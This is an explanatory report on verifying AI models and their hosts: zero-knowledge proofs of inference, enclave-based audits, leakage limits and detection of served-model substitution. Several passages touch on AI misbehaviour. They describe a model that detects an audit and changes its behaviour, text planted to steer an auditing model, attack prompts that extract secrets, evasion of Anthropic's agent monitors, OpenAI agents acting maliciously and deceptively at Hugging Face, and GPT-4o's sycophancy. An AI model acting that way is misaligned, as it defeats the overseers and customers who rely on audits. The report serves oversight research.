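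To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer must also mix random numbers into what it reveals. Sable does not yet do this. Each of its proofs reveals a small part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that someone could recover all the weights from about 19,000 proofs. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

### Early proofs and three ways to publish a score

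The largest language model South and colleagues used was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, which is far too small to be useful to a hospital. The proving times they published are for a single run of each model.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Size of the key needed to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 715 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
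| LSTM, an older type of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

The image generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT but took about a twentieth of the time to prove, because proving time depends on how many operations a model performs. One run of nanoGPT produces one token, so proving a 100-token answer on a single machine would take more than three days. A nanoGPT proof was 0.7 MB and took only 2.7 seconds to check.

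A test has many questions, and South and colleagues describe three ways to combine the proofs. The developer can publish them all in a bundle, which lets anyone calculate the score but also exposes the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. It can make one further proof that all the others are valid, which takes more computation and still reveals the answers. Or it can prove only the final score and keep the answers secret. The last option protects the developer best, but it prevents outsiders from finding problems that an average hides. The paper's example is a face-recognition system with a good overall score that works much better on white and male faces.

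### Proofs for models of useful size

Proofs have since become much faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) produced proofs for Meta's language model Llama-2-7B and every model in a standard industry benchmark for small devices, all on one server. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 388 seconds to prove an inference by Llama-2-7B. The proof is only 183 kB and takes 2.4 seconds to check.

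Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public Meta model with 400 billion parameters, 1.6 million times as many as South and colleagues' nanoGPT. Maverick uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token, and the proving work grows with that number. Solberg's figures for Sable appeared the same month.

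| System and model | GPU | Text covered | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221–226 s | 18.78 MB per request | 17 s per request | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB (141 MB) | 18.8 s | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB (362 MB) | 40.2 s | No |
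| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB (111 MB) | 20.2 s | No |

FlashProve also takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one commitment lasts for roughly 16 million requests, far more than any test would use. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the prover needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory and handles 17 tokens a second with one request at a time and 111 with batches of 24.

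The figures in the table aren't directly comparable. FlashProve's default proof covers only one new token, the most likely one to follow the text in the request. That is enough for a multiple-choice exam, where the answer is a single letter. At the published speed, proving 500 such answers would take about 80 minutes on one H100 and produce 9.4 GB of proofs. The hospital's more important test, on discharge summaries, would often exceed FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. Sable could prove 500 cases of 4,096 tokens in about 13 hours. This would cost $32 at Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents per proof, but it would work only for a model with public weights.

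FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a longer answer, though by a looser rule. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, this mode accepts truncated answers. In a safety test, a developer could then prove only the harmless opening of an answer that later turned dangerous. Sable avoids this by also proving that the model stopped where its rules required. Sable also covers models that choose among likely tokens at random, by deriving the random choices partly from a number that the checker supplies. A developer who could pick that number could rerun a question until the model answered correctly, then prove only that run.

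Checking a random part of the computation takes much less compute than checking all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that takes 12 milliseconds to check, but each proof discloses some of the weights. *FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher, aims to keep them hidden. It took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that this version reveals nothing is unfinished. With its default settings, it would also accept an answer in which just under half the tokens broke the model's rules. Such a check could catch a host that answers whole requests with a cheap model, but it is poor evidence for an exam score because changing one letter can make a wrong answer right.

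### When a proof is worth its cost

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as needing further research, with costs orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. None of the four large vendors it examined sold them. The November results show that the method now works on a large model, but its overhead is still too high for everyday service. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running Maverick on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A speaker at the AViD workshop said that two years of rapid progress had made real-time proofs for leading models plausible in the coming years.

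Testing a model requires far fewer answers from it than running it as a public service. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about software audits in general. Their framework, ZKMLOps, manages the steps of a proof: choosing what to prove, committing to the model and data, running the proof software, and storing the evidence for an auditor. In their main example, a financial firm shows that an approved risk model produced a particular result from approved data.

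Scaramuzza and colleagues tested the framework with two proof systems, on models for tabular data and on versions of MobileNet-v2, an image model. The framework's own overhead stayed stable and became negligible relative to the proofs as they grew. The proofs themselves still required a lot of computation, so the researchers recommend them for audits on demand, when an auditor asks about particular results and neither side can accept the weaker guarantees of a less demanding method. A firm that has to check a continuous stream of answers would do better with enclaves or random sampling.

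The same paper uses Volkswagen's emissions scandal to show why companies need such checks. A proof would catch a company that used a better-behaved model for the audit than the one it deployed. But Volkswagen's cars carried software that detected the test and changed how the car ran. If a model similarly detected an audit and changed its behaviour, the proof would correctly show that its weights had passed, even though the model behaved differently in deployment.

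### Proofs and enclaves compared

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Must be sound | The chip maker's keys and firmware, and the machine's physical security | The cryptography, the checking program and the published equations |
| Test questions | Can stay hidden from the developer | The developer has to see them |
| Extra computing for ordinary inference | From under 5% to about 25% | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time for FlashProve |
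| Model that is tested | The usual version, if it fits | An integer version in FlashProve and Sable |
| Software tools | Can run inside the enclave | Need their own proofs, or someone has to rerun them |
| Human graders | Usually work outside | Always work outside |

Proofs take much longer than an enclave, but the extra time is often acceptable for a test. Without proofs, the 500 exam answers would take roughly a minute of GPU time. An enclave with the worst performance loss that Phala measured would add about 15 seconds, while FlashProve would add more than an hour.

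No chip maker, host or thief with a stolen attestation key can forge a proof, but a proof still depends on software and on the people who write definitions. FlashProve exists as a paper, as a protocol in the proof assistant Lean, and as running code, and Pogorelec reports that its makers don't promise that all three match. They provide a slow checker, written in Lean, that accepts only statements their security theorem covers, and it agreed with the fast checker on every test proof. Some older systems, including the one South and colleagues used, also need secret random numbers during setup, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. FlashProve avoids that risk by relying on hash functions.

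Somebody also has to read the equations, because a developer could write them for a program that looks up the right answers in a table, and truthfully prove that this "model" scored 100%. Solberg therefore warns that a checker must never accept the model's constants and tables from the party being examined without an independent source. Reading the equations reveals the model's architecture, which its developer may regard as a trade secret. South and colleagues' system revealed the general type of model. *NanoZK* reduces one leak by making every part of its proof about the same size, between 3.2 and 3.7 KB, so that the size does not reveal the model's dimensions. An enclave can hide the architecture more easily, but its users then have to approve code they cannot read.

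The enclave has the clearest advantage when the test is secret. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the auditor, but the developer must see the questions to produce it. The auditor can withhold the questions until the developer has committed to its weights, but then needs new questions for the next model. The two sides could also produce the proof inside an enclave. A hardware flaw might then leak the weights or the questions, but it would not let anyone forge the score.

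Tests of AI agents are difficult for both zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves. If a test runs a program that the model wrote, the developer can prove that the model wrote it, but proving that it ran correctly without revealing the program is much harder, as South and colleagues acknowledge. If the program can be public, the auditor can run it. When an agent reads a website, a proof can show how the model responded to a certain page, but not that the page was real. An enclave has the same problem with any website outside it. Human graders can sign their marks, and the developer can prove that it averaged them correctly, but neither method can establish that the marks were fair.

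### A proved score and the model on sale

A proof of a test result describes a past computation, so the host could keep the tested weights for generating proofs and serve the hospital a cheaper model. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of a score can confirm a scientific result but cannot show which model a customer gets.

The hospital needs a second proof to show that weights with the same hash produced the answer to its own request. The doctor doesn't have to wait for this proof. Under what South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the host sends the answer immediately and the proof later, or proves only the answers that a customer challenges. Each proof covers one answer, so assurance across many answers depends on checking a sample of them.

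Even an honest host could fail such a challenge, because it would normally serve the floating-point model while the proof covers the integer version. The two versions sometimes choose different tokens, and one different token can change the rest of an answer. In Sable, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard set of Wikipedia articles. FlashProve's integer version differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text.

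The host can solve this by serving the integer version, provided the auditor tested that version too. Solberg's software for serving it took 1.9 seconds on a 4,096-token request, compared with about 1.1 seconds for a fast conventional set-up. The loss of quality may be acceptable, since two newer models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original scores on MMLU and within 1.7 points on a mathematics test.

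As with attestation, the evidence must cover both the weights and any hidden instructions the host adds. Solberg requires the customer to see all the text the model received, including those instructions. Many companies want to keep their instructions secret, so *FlashProve-Next* includes them in the commitment, and a host that changed them could no longer produce a valid proof.

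## Auditing code and records that the auditor may not read

The hospital cannot learn from a test score whether the host's software keeps copies of patients' notes, or whether the developer trained a new model on them. The evidence is in source code and training records, which companies are reluctant to show to outsiders. Attestation alone doesn't settle such questions when the code is private, since the customer can then confirm only that something with a certain hash is running (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

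A company can instead let a program read the private files inside an enclave and release only a verdict. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a regulator that wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted. The two sides agree on an AI model and a prompt, the model examines the code, and the system can output only YES or NO. A conventional checking tool can also do the reading, and it is more predictable but answers fewer kinds of question.

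### Two certificates for the same source code

Imamura, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, relies on automated checks that both sides can specify in advance. Suppose the hospital wants evidence that the host's software never writes patients' notes to disk. A tool for taint analysis can trace where data from a particular input might go. The host sends its private source code, *S*, to two enclaves. One compiles the code and the other checks it, and each signs a certificate:

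build certificate = Sign(builder's measurement, H(*S*), H(build settings), measurement of the compiled program)

audit certificate = Sign(checker's measurement, H(*S*), H(build settings), check settings, verdict)

When the hospital connects to the host, it also receives an ordinary attestation with the measurement of the program now running. The hospital's computer then confirms three things:

1. Genuine enclaves signed both certificates, and their measurements match the published builder and checker.
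2. The measurement of the running program matches the one in the build certificate.
3. Both certificates contain the same hash of the source code and the same hash of the build settings.

It follows that the running program came from the source code that received the verdict, although the hospital has seen neither. If the host has a clean version checked and then runs a different one, the second comparison fails. If it also puts the different version through the builder, the second comparison succeeds but the third fails. The host doesn't need a reproducible build, because the hospital never has to compile anything. (The design is unrelated to the similarly named *Attestable Audits*, in which Schnabl and colleagues test a secret model.)

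How much the verdict shows depends on the check that produced it. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many strange inputs, can show that nothing failed during that run. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of faults, but only under its stated assumptions. The host can also run many checks and show the hospital only the favourable results, as a developer can with test scores, so Imamura advises customers to specify the checks they require. Checking the source code alone can also miss a library loaded at startup, since someone could replace the library without changing the program's own measurement.

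The choice of machine also matters, because a host with a stolen attestation key could forge both certificates. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from current enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000, and recommends an operator with nothing to gain from cheating either side.

The prototype covers only the audit certificate. It ran a syntax check and Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes, on a Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave, then signed the result together with the script's hash. The harder part, linking both certificates to a running commercial service, has been designed but not built.

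### An AI model that reads the files

Many audit questions, such as whether a company's code does what the company publicly claims, are too loosely defined for a standard scanner to decide. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes audits in which a language model inside an enclave searches private code for backdoors, unsafe dependencies and known weaknesses. Linking the audit to the code's hash also links it to any attested output of that code, by the same reasoning that links Imamura's certificates.

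Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built and tried such a system at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. The outside auditor starts with a broad question, which the auditor's software breaks into smaller true-or-false questions. For each of these:

1. The company has already given the enclave a signed list of its files and their hashes, so it can't alter a file during the audit.
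2. The model in the enclave searches and reads the files, making up to 50 requests.
3. The company and the enclave both add each request and reply to a running hash, so neither can alter the record later without the other noticing.
4. Ordinary code lets through one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error.
5. The company countersigns, and the auditor receives the signed answer without any explanation.

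At the end, the enclave writes a full account of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the company can open it. The company could show the account to a court if someone disputed the audit.

Rowstron tried the system on 21 published computer-science projects, treating their public code as private. Each audit covered five broad questions and took 20 to 85 minutes. Rowstron then repeated the audits with the wrong research paper attached to each project, and also put the questions to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files.

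| Question | Answers with the right paper | Answers with a wrong paper | Coding tool disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no | 0 |
| Did this code produce the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 0 |
| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 changed | 5 |
| Is it production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 changed | 2 |
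| Are all cryptographic functions correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 changed | 4 |

The system did well on the two questions about the paper. It rejected every mismatched paper, though this was an easy test because the wrong paper described an entirely different project. A harder test arose by accident when an early draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on the number of questions before those limits were in the code. The system detected that they were missing.

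The other three questions concerned only the code, so changing the paper should have made no difference, but 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the figure at less than 20%, which is correct only if the total includes the 42 answers about the paper. On cryptography, the question that matters most for security, five answers switched between yes and no. An auditor who asked only once would not have known that a second run might reverse the answer.

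The coding tool disagreed with 11 of the system's 105 answers. The system judged one project, StreamBox, complete and tested, but the tool found that its source files were empty skeletons. In another project, the system reported insecure home-made cryptography, but the tool found none. The true number of errors could be higher, because the tool used the same family of models as the system and Rowstron did not check every answer by hand.

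The trial was also less private than the design. Rowstron simulated the enclave on an ordinary processor and sent the files to Gemini over the internet, so a company using this version would have to show its code to Google. A smaller model could run inside the enclave but would probably make more mistakes. Large open models can now run on confidential GPUs, as one did in the Tinfoil test, so the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy is smaller than it was.

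### From "Was our data used in training?" to yes or no

Rowstron's auditor chooses questions as the audit proceeds. Auditor-in-a-box, an open-source prototype released in 2026, instead requires both sides to sign the whole procedure beforehand. The signed plan fixes the inputs, the exact prompts and code, the model, and the form of the answer. Both sides then send encrypted data to an enclave, which carries out only that plan. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* sets out a protocol of this kind for companies that want to monitor conversations for misuse. The enclave runs only queries within the agreed scope, and both sides must sign again to change it.

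Suppose the hospital suspects that the developer trained its newest model on patients' notes. The two sides might disagree about whether the question "Was our data used in training?" covers a reworded note, or a summary that the old model wrote from a note. They could agree to ask instead, "Do the files used to train model M contain passages, exact or reworded, from at least five of the 10,000 notes that the hospital sent between January and June?"

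Their plan might have three steps:

1. Ordinary code looks for long runs of words that appear both in a note and in the training files, ignoring stock phrases that many hospitals use. It also picks out the training passages most similar to each note.
2. An open model compares each note with those passages and decides whether any is a reworded copy.
3. Ordinary code counts the notes with a match. It returns "yes" if there are five or more and "no" otherwise.

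Before signing, both sides test the plan on invented notes. They check that the answer is "yes" when 20 of these notes, some reworded, are hidden in a mock training set, and "no" when none are. They then sign the plan, check the enclave's attestation, and encrypt their real files with the enclave's key. The enclave runs the plan, signs the answer together with hashes of the plan and both sets of files, and shuts down. If the answer is "no", the hospital learns that this procedure found fewer than five matches in the files the developer supplied, but not how many.

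Using ordinary code for the exact matching and counting makes the answer more dependable. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether solutions to a map-colouring puzzle were valid, and it was right only 35% of the time. It did better when they asked it to write a program to check them. Newer models are far more capable, but a simple program still counts more reliably and with less compute.

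Ordinary code also has to narrow the search, because a model can't read a large training set quickly. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) had small models read every record in a private database so that an observer couldn't tell which records were relevant. Each record took about two to three seconds, so 100,000 records would take more than two days on one machine. Duddu and He consider larger databases prohibitive.

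### How much a short answer can reveal

Someone who receives one yes-or-no answer a week sees one of 2⁵² possible sequences in a year. The answers can therefore carry at most

log₂(2⁵²) = 52 bits

however cleverly the questioner phrases the questions. At this rate, stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take almost five years. Copying even a small compressed model of 32 billion bits would take about 600 million years.

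The limit depends on counting every possible output. If the enclave can also return "error", each answer carries up to log₂(3) (about 1.6) bits, and the yearly limit rises to 82 bits. Rowstron's four possible answers carry two bits each, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. One session is therefore not enough to extract a 256-bit key, but four could be. The company has to approve each session, so it can refuse a fourth.

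Response time can also leak information. If the model takes ten minutes when it finds a match and two when it doesn't, the questioner can learn from the delay whether there was a match, even if the answer doesn't say. Rowstron suggests giving every answer after the same interval, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. A restart also must not reset a weekly limit on answers, so the enclave needs to keep its count of past answers in an outside log that the questioner can't roll back.

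The cap protects large secrets such as code and weights, but even a single bit can be damaging if it answers a question like "Is the company negotiating a merger?" The company has to protect small secrets like this one by refusing the question.

An auditor would often prefer a sentence of explanation to a bare "no", but it is much harder to control what free text reveals. Duddu and He gave small models documents containing sensitive details and used attack prompts to extract them. Without safeguards, 59% to 100% of the answers revealed something sensitive, depending on the model. The researchers then trained the models to resist such prompts and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. This reduced the share of leaking answers to between 1% and 3%.

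That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep asking. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, 40 attempts have about a 70% chance of producing at least one leak. The measured rates may also be too low, because Qwen3-8B both filtered the answers and judged whether they still leaked, and it could miss the same disguised secret both times. A cap on the number of possible outputs avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a model recognising a secret.

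### Disputes over the question and the verdict

The wording of a plan can decide the result before anyone supplies data. If the threshold were 50 notes instead of five, a developer that had used 49 could truthfully get a "no". The auditor-in-a-box paper compares the negotiation to drafting a contract, in which one side writes a version and the other edits it. Its demonstration includes tools for estimating how often a prompt would give false alarms or miss real cases. These help only if the sample data resembles the private data, and neither side can look at the other's files to check. A hospital without technical staff would also need its own expert to notice a loophole in the code.

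Even a well-written plan will sometimes give the wrong answer. If a weekly check wrongly returned "yes" 5% of the time, an innocent developer would face two or three false accusations a year. The prototype includes appeals for this reason. The accused party can correct a data error and rerun the check, or propose another question whose answer would clear it. For example, the developer might ask the enclave to check whether the matching passages also appear in a public collection of sample medical notes. Appeals run inside the enclave under signed prompts, so neither side can use them to extract extra data.

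A dishonest developer could abuse this process by making one small change after another until the "yes" disappeared. To discourage this, the enclave records every appeal in a public log, including the ones it rejects, so that anyone can tell a developer with one accepted correction from one with 30 failed attempts.

The prototype's creators argue that they can make the check more sensitive and tolerate more false alarms, because a wrongly accused party will have evidence that clears it. This is too optimistic, because the developer can't see the hospital's notes and so may not know which passage caused the alarm or why the model flagged it as a copy. Appeals also do little for the hospital when the enclave wrongly returns "no", since the hospital can't tell from that answer that a mistake has occurred. The plan could give the hospital one rerun with a different model, though this would release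 another bit.

The prototype is not ready for a real dispute. It runs its example plans in a real enclave, but no determined opponent has tried to break it. Anyone can sign in as either party in the public demonstration, and a restart may erase the plans and data.

### Misleading files and missing files

The company under audit supplies the files, so it can put text in them meant to steer the model towards a favourable verdict. Rowstron accepts that the system can't keep such text out, because the model has to read the files to audit them. The defence is a signed record of everything the model read, which would expose the planted text later. But only the company can decrypt the full record. The auditor would first need a reason for suspicion, and then a contract or court order that forced the company to open it.

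Shumailov and colleagues identify a related dilemma with open models. Both sides can inspect the model, but the company can also practise on its own copy until it finds text that fools it. Auditor-in-a-box could pick one of several models at random at the last moment, so the text would have to fool them all. Each side could also add a private filter that looks for manipulation and can return only a tiny output. These measures might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but they would be weaker against a government that knew the models, controlled all the data and could practise for months without showing anyone the files.

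Leaving files out is simpler than planting text in them. In the training example, the developer could omit the folder that contains the hospital's notes, and the enclave would return "no", which would be correct for the files it received. Hashes would show that the developer didn't change the files it submitted, and Duddu and He add a signed statement that the model scanned every record in the enclave's database. But neither the hashes nor the statement would reveal a record that never entered the enclave.

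The developer could make omission harder by committing to its training files when training begins, before it knows what anyone will ask. The enclave could then reject any set of files that didn't match the commitment. Even so, the developer might have left the folder out of the original commitment, or trained on it in a separate run. To rule that out, someone has to look at how the developer trains its models.

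The auditor-in-a-box proposal therefore combines the enclave with visits by an outside auditor. The auditor gets broad access for a short time, learns where the records are, and turns the most important questions into plans. The enclave then answers each question every week. The auditor returns periodically to check that the plans still receive the company's live records, and to look for new systems and new questions. The proposal suggests that this also gives assurance that nothing is happening elsewhere, but an auditor can overlook a system, and the company can start another one the day after the visit.

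### Sending a person instead

Visits of this kind already happen. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. A visitor can follow a clue that nobody anticipated, or ask an engineer why a folder is missing. Trail of Bits found WhatsApp's unmeasured configuration files because its reviewers could examine the whole design, and a list of yes-or-no questions drawn up beforehand might well have omitted them.

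According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders who investigate serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. An enclave could handle the search of the training data, which is close to the hospital's example. People would still have to conduct the interviews and judge whether an answer sounded evasive.

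Human auditors have disadvantages that an enclave avoids. A visitor who reads a secret training method can't forget it, and may later work for a competitor. Companies can forbid copying, supervise the visit and require a confidentiality agreement, but these measures depend on the visitor's honesty and on someone noticing a breach. Human auditors are also expensive, and few people are qualified and acceptable to both sides, so a weekly visit to every developer is unrealistic.

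Supervised access can also become almost as narrow as a signed plan. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of activity and seven agreed questions, and METR couldn't run the main model involved. There were too many transcripts for the investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6, using roughly $400,000 worth of AI services. METR found that one of these AI analyses failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A person who replaces the enclave may therefore still depend on an unreliable AI reader, but can notice the problem and go back to the original transcript.

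An enclave suits a narrow question that needs answering every week, such as whether a particular customer's notes have entered the training files. A vetted person is better at working out what to ask and at investigating after something has gone wrong. A middle course would be for the company to control what leaves its premises, as *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes for examining models. A visiting auditor could write new queries about the code and records on the company's machines, but take away only short, reviewed findings.

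## Checking that customers are served the model that was tested

A visiting auditor may examine a developer's code and training records and sign a report in March, but the hospital will still be sending notes to the same web address in December. To rely on the report then, the hospital needs evidence that the address serves the model the auditor examined. The evidence it can get depends mostly on how much the host cooperates.

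### What a model name leaves open

The hospital requests a service by model name, but the host can keep that name while changing the weights, the precision at which it runs them, the hidden instructions it adds (the system prompt), the safety filters, or the software that routes each request to a machine. The host usually makes such changes for honest reasons, such as fixing a fault or coping with heavy traffic, but the auditor's findings may still stop applying.

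*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* defines the missing property, referential stability. A system's name is stable over a given context, such as a period, a country or a group of customers, if it leads to the same configuration every time someone in that context uses it. A safety claim that relies on an unstable name is "unbound". It may be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can use the name to find that system again.

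A provider can change the model behind a name without changing the name, much as a branch name in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, points to newer code whenever someone adds to the branch. But auditors and regulators often treat model names like Git's commit hashes, which always identify the same code. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats an audit as informative until the provider declares a change.

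In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that the model had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI said the update had given too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a researcher who had tested GPT-4o a week earlier couldn't tell whether the findings still held.

OpenAI returns a label called a system fingerprint with some answers, which it describes as identifying the configuration that handled the request. *Referential Security* tested whether customers could use this label as a version number, and collected 69,600 labels between 11 March and 10 May 2026. The labels came from sending the same prompt 100 times in a row to each of six model names, always from one US account and with the same settings.

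| Model name | Share of answers with the commonest label | Different labels seen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dated 13 May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, dated 20 November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, undated | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4o, dated 6 August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4.1, dated 14 April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, undated | 7.2% | 223 |

Dated model names are supposed to refer to fixed snapshots, yet even the one with the fewest labels returned 37 in two months. OpenAI didn't necessarily change the weights each time, since new server software or a different type of chip might be enough to change the label. OpenAI has never published exactly what goes into it. The labels carry some information, since the undated GPT-4o name, which OpenAI says points to the August 2024 snapshot, shared 121 labels with that snapshot. But a customer who sees a new label can't tell whether the change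 affects the answers. OpenAI now lists the label field as deprecated, and its newer programming interface omits it.

### Testing the served model from outside

The hospital's auditor can send prompts to the service and compare the answers with those of a genuine copy of the tested model, without help from the host. If the weights are public, the auditor can run that copy itself. Otherwise, it can only compare against the answers it saved during the original test.

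Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how well such comparisons work by simulating a dishonest host. They replaced open models, mostly with copies whose weights they had rounded to 8 bits, a common way to cut costs.

| Check | What it can detect | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on each model's writing style | A different model (about 98% accuracy in earlier research) or a different size from the same family (about 80%) | 8-bit copies, with accuracy of 49–52%, no better than a coin toss |
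| Asking the model what it is | Often the model's family and developer | Size and precision, which models gave correctly less than 5% of the time |
| Comparing the spread of answers | Some larger models at 8 bits | Smaller models at 8 bits, and any model when the host swapped only a fifth of the answers |
| Benchmark scores | A clearly weaker model | Most 8-bit copies, such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama that scored 77.8% on MMLU instead of 78.2% |
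| Comparing token probabilities | 8-bit copies and small changes of version | Anything, if the host withholds the probabilities |

Asking a model to identify itself is the easiest check to defeat. When Cai and colleagues gave three other companies' models a hidden instruction to identify themselves as Meta's Llama, the models usually did.

The comparison of answers in the third row uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. The auditor asks the host and the genuine copy the same questions many times, then counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token:

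*D* = average match between two host answers + average match between two genuine answers − 2 × average match between a host answer and a genuine answer

Suppose two host answers agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two genuine answers. If a host answer and a genuine answer also agree at 20, *D* is 0 and the auditor has no reason for suspicion. If they agree at only 17, *D* is 6. To judge whether 6 could be chance, the auditor mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates *D*, repeating this 1,000 times. If the original *D* is higher than 95% of the shuffled values, the auditor counts it as evidence of a different model.

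For smaller models, this test detected the 8-bit copy less than one time in five. It did better on larger models, but when Cai and colleagues mixed answers so that one in five came from the 8-bit copy and the rest were genuine, the test flagged the host about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

An honest host can also fail the test. Cai and colleagues set commercial services and their own copies of two open models to always choose the most likely next token, which should in theory produce identical text. Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly. The cause was probably differences in hardware and serving software, and the changing OpenAI labels suggest that such differences are common. An auditor who makes the test sensitive enough to catch an 8-bit copy may get a false alarm whenever the host replaces its servers.

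The probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens gave the strongest evidence of whether a host was serving the tested model. Changing the weights usually changes these probabilities even when the output text stays the same. But the auditor needs the genuine weights for comparison, and the host has to reveal the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the top 20 tokens at each position, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

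A host that recognises well-known benchmark questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Referential Security* proposes that the auditor publish one set of test prompts, so that anyone can repeat the check, and keep a second set secret and replace it regularly. If the answers to the public prompts stay the same while the answers to the secret ones change, the host has probably adapted to the test. The secret prompts also have to look like ordinary traffic. A hospital, for example, could write notes for invented patients and send them among the real ones.

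Neither study measured how often hosts cheat. Cai and colleagues made the substitutions themselves, and the OpenAI labels record changes of unknown importance. The two studies' results suggest that outside tests are worth running against a host that swaps in a much smaller model for everyone, the swap that saves the most money. The tests offer little protection against a careful host that rounds the weights or cheats on a minority of requests.

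### Committing first and rechecking a sample

A host that cooperates a little can give the auditor something firmer to check. AFTUNE, the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, has the host record its work on every request and lets the customer choose later which records to test. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and AFTUNE divides the stack into blocks of, say, four layers each:

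1. The developer has already published a hash of the model's weights.
2. As the host answers a request, it saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer their hashes.
3. Later the customer picks a request and a block at random.
4. An enclave at the host loads the weights of that block and the saved numbers, and checks both against the hashes.
5. The enclave reruns the block and compares the result with what the host recorded. The customer learns only whether the two agree.

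The host has to commit to its work before it knows what the customer will check, so it can't cheat only on the parts that won't be checked. The enclave holds just one block at a time, so its memory can be much smaller than the model. In the published tests, the enclave had 16 GB of memory and no GPU.

If a fraction *f* of the answers is wrong and the auditor fully checks *k* answers at random, the chance that every check misses is

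(1 − *f*)ᵏ

This is the same arithmetic as for random inspections under a treaty. With 300 checks, it gives these results:

| Share of wrong answers | Chance that 300 checks all miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.02% | 94% |

Sampling works well against a host that wants to save money, since it has to cheat often for the savings to matter, but badly against a host that targets one customer. If a hospital receives 2,000 of the host's 10 million answers and is the only customer given a cheaper model, 0.02% of all answers come from the wrong model, and an auditor who samples from the whole service will probably miss them. The hospital should sample its own requests, where every answer would come from the wrong model and the first check would detect the substitution.

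The formula also holds only if checking a wrong answer always exposes it, but AFTUNE checks individual blocks. If the host ran an entirely different model, checking almost any block would reveal it. If the host tampered with one block out of eight, checking one random block would catch it only one time in eight. With 1% of answers affected, 300 such checks would have a 69% chance of missing the tampering entirely, and the auditor would need about 2,400 to bring that risk back to 5%.

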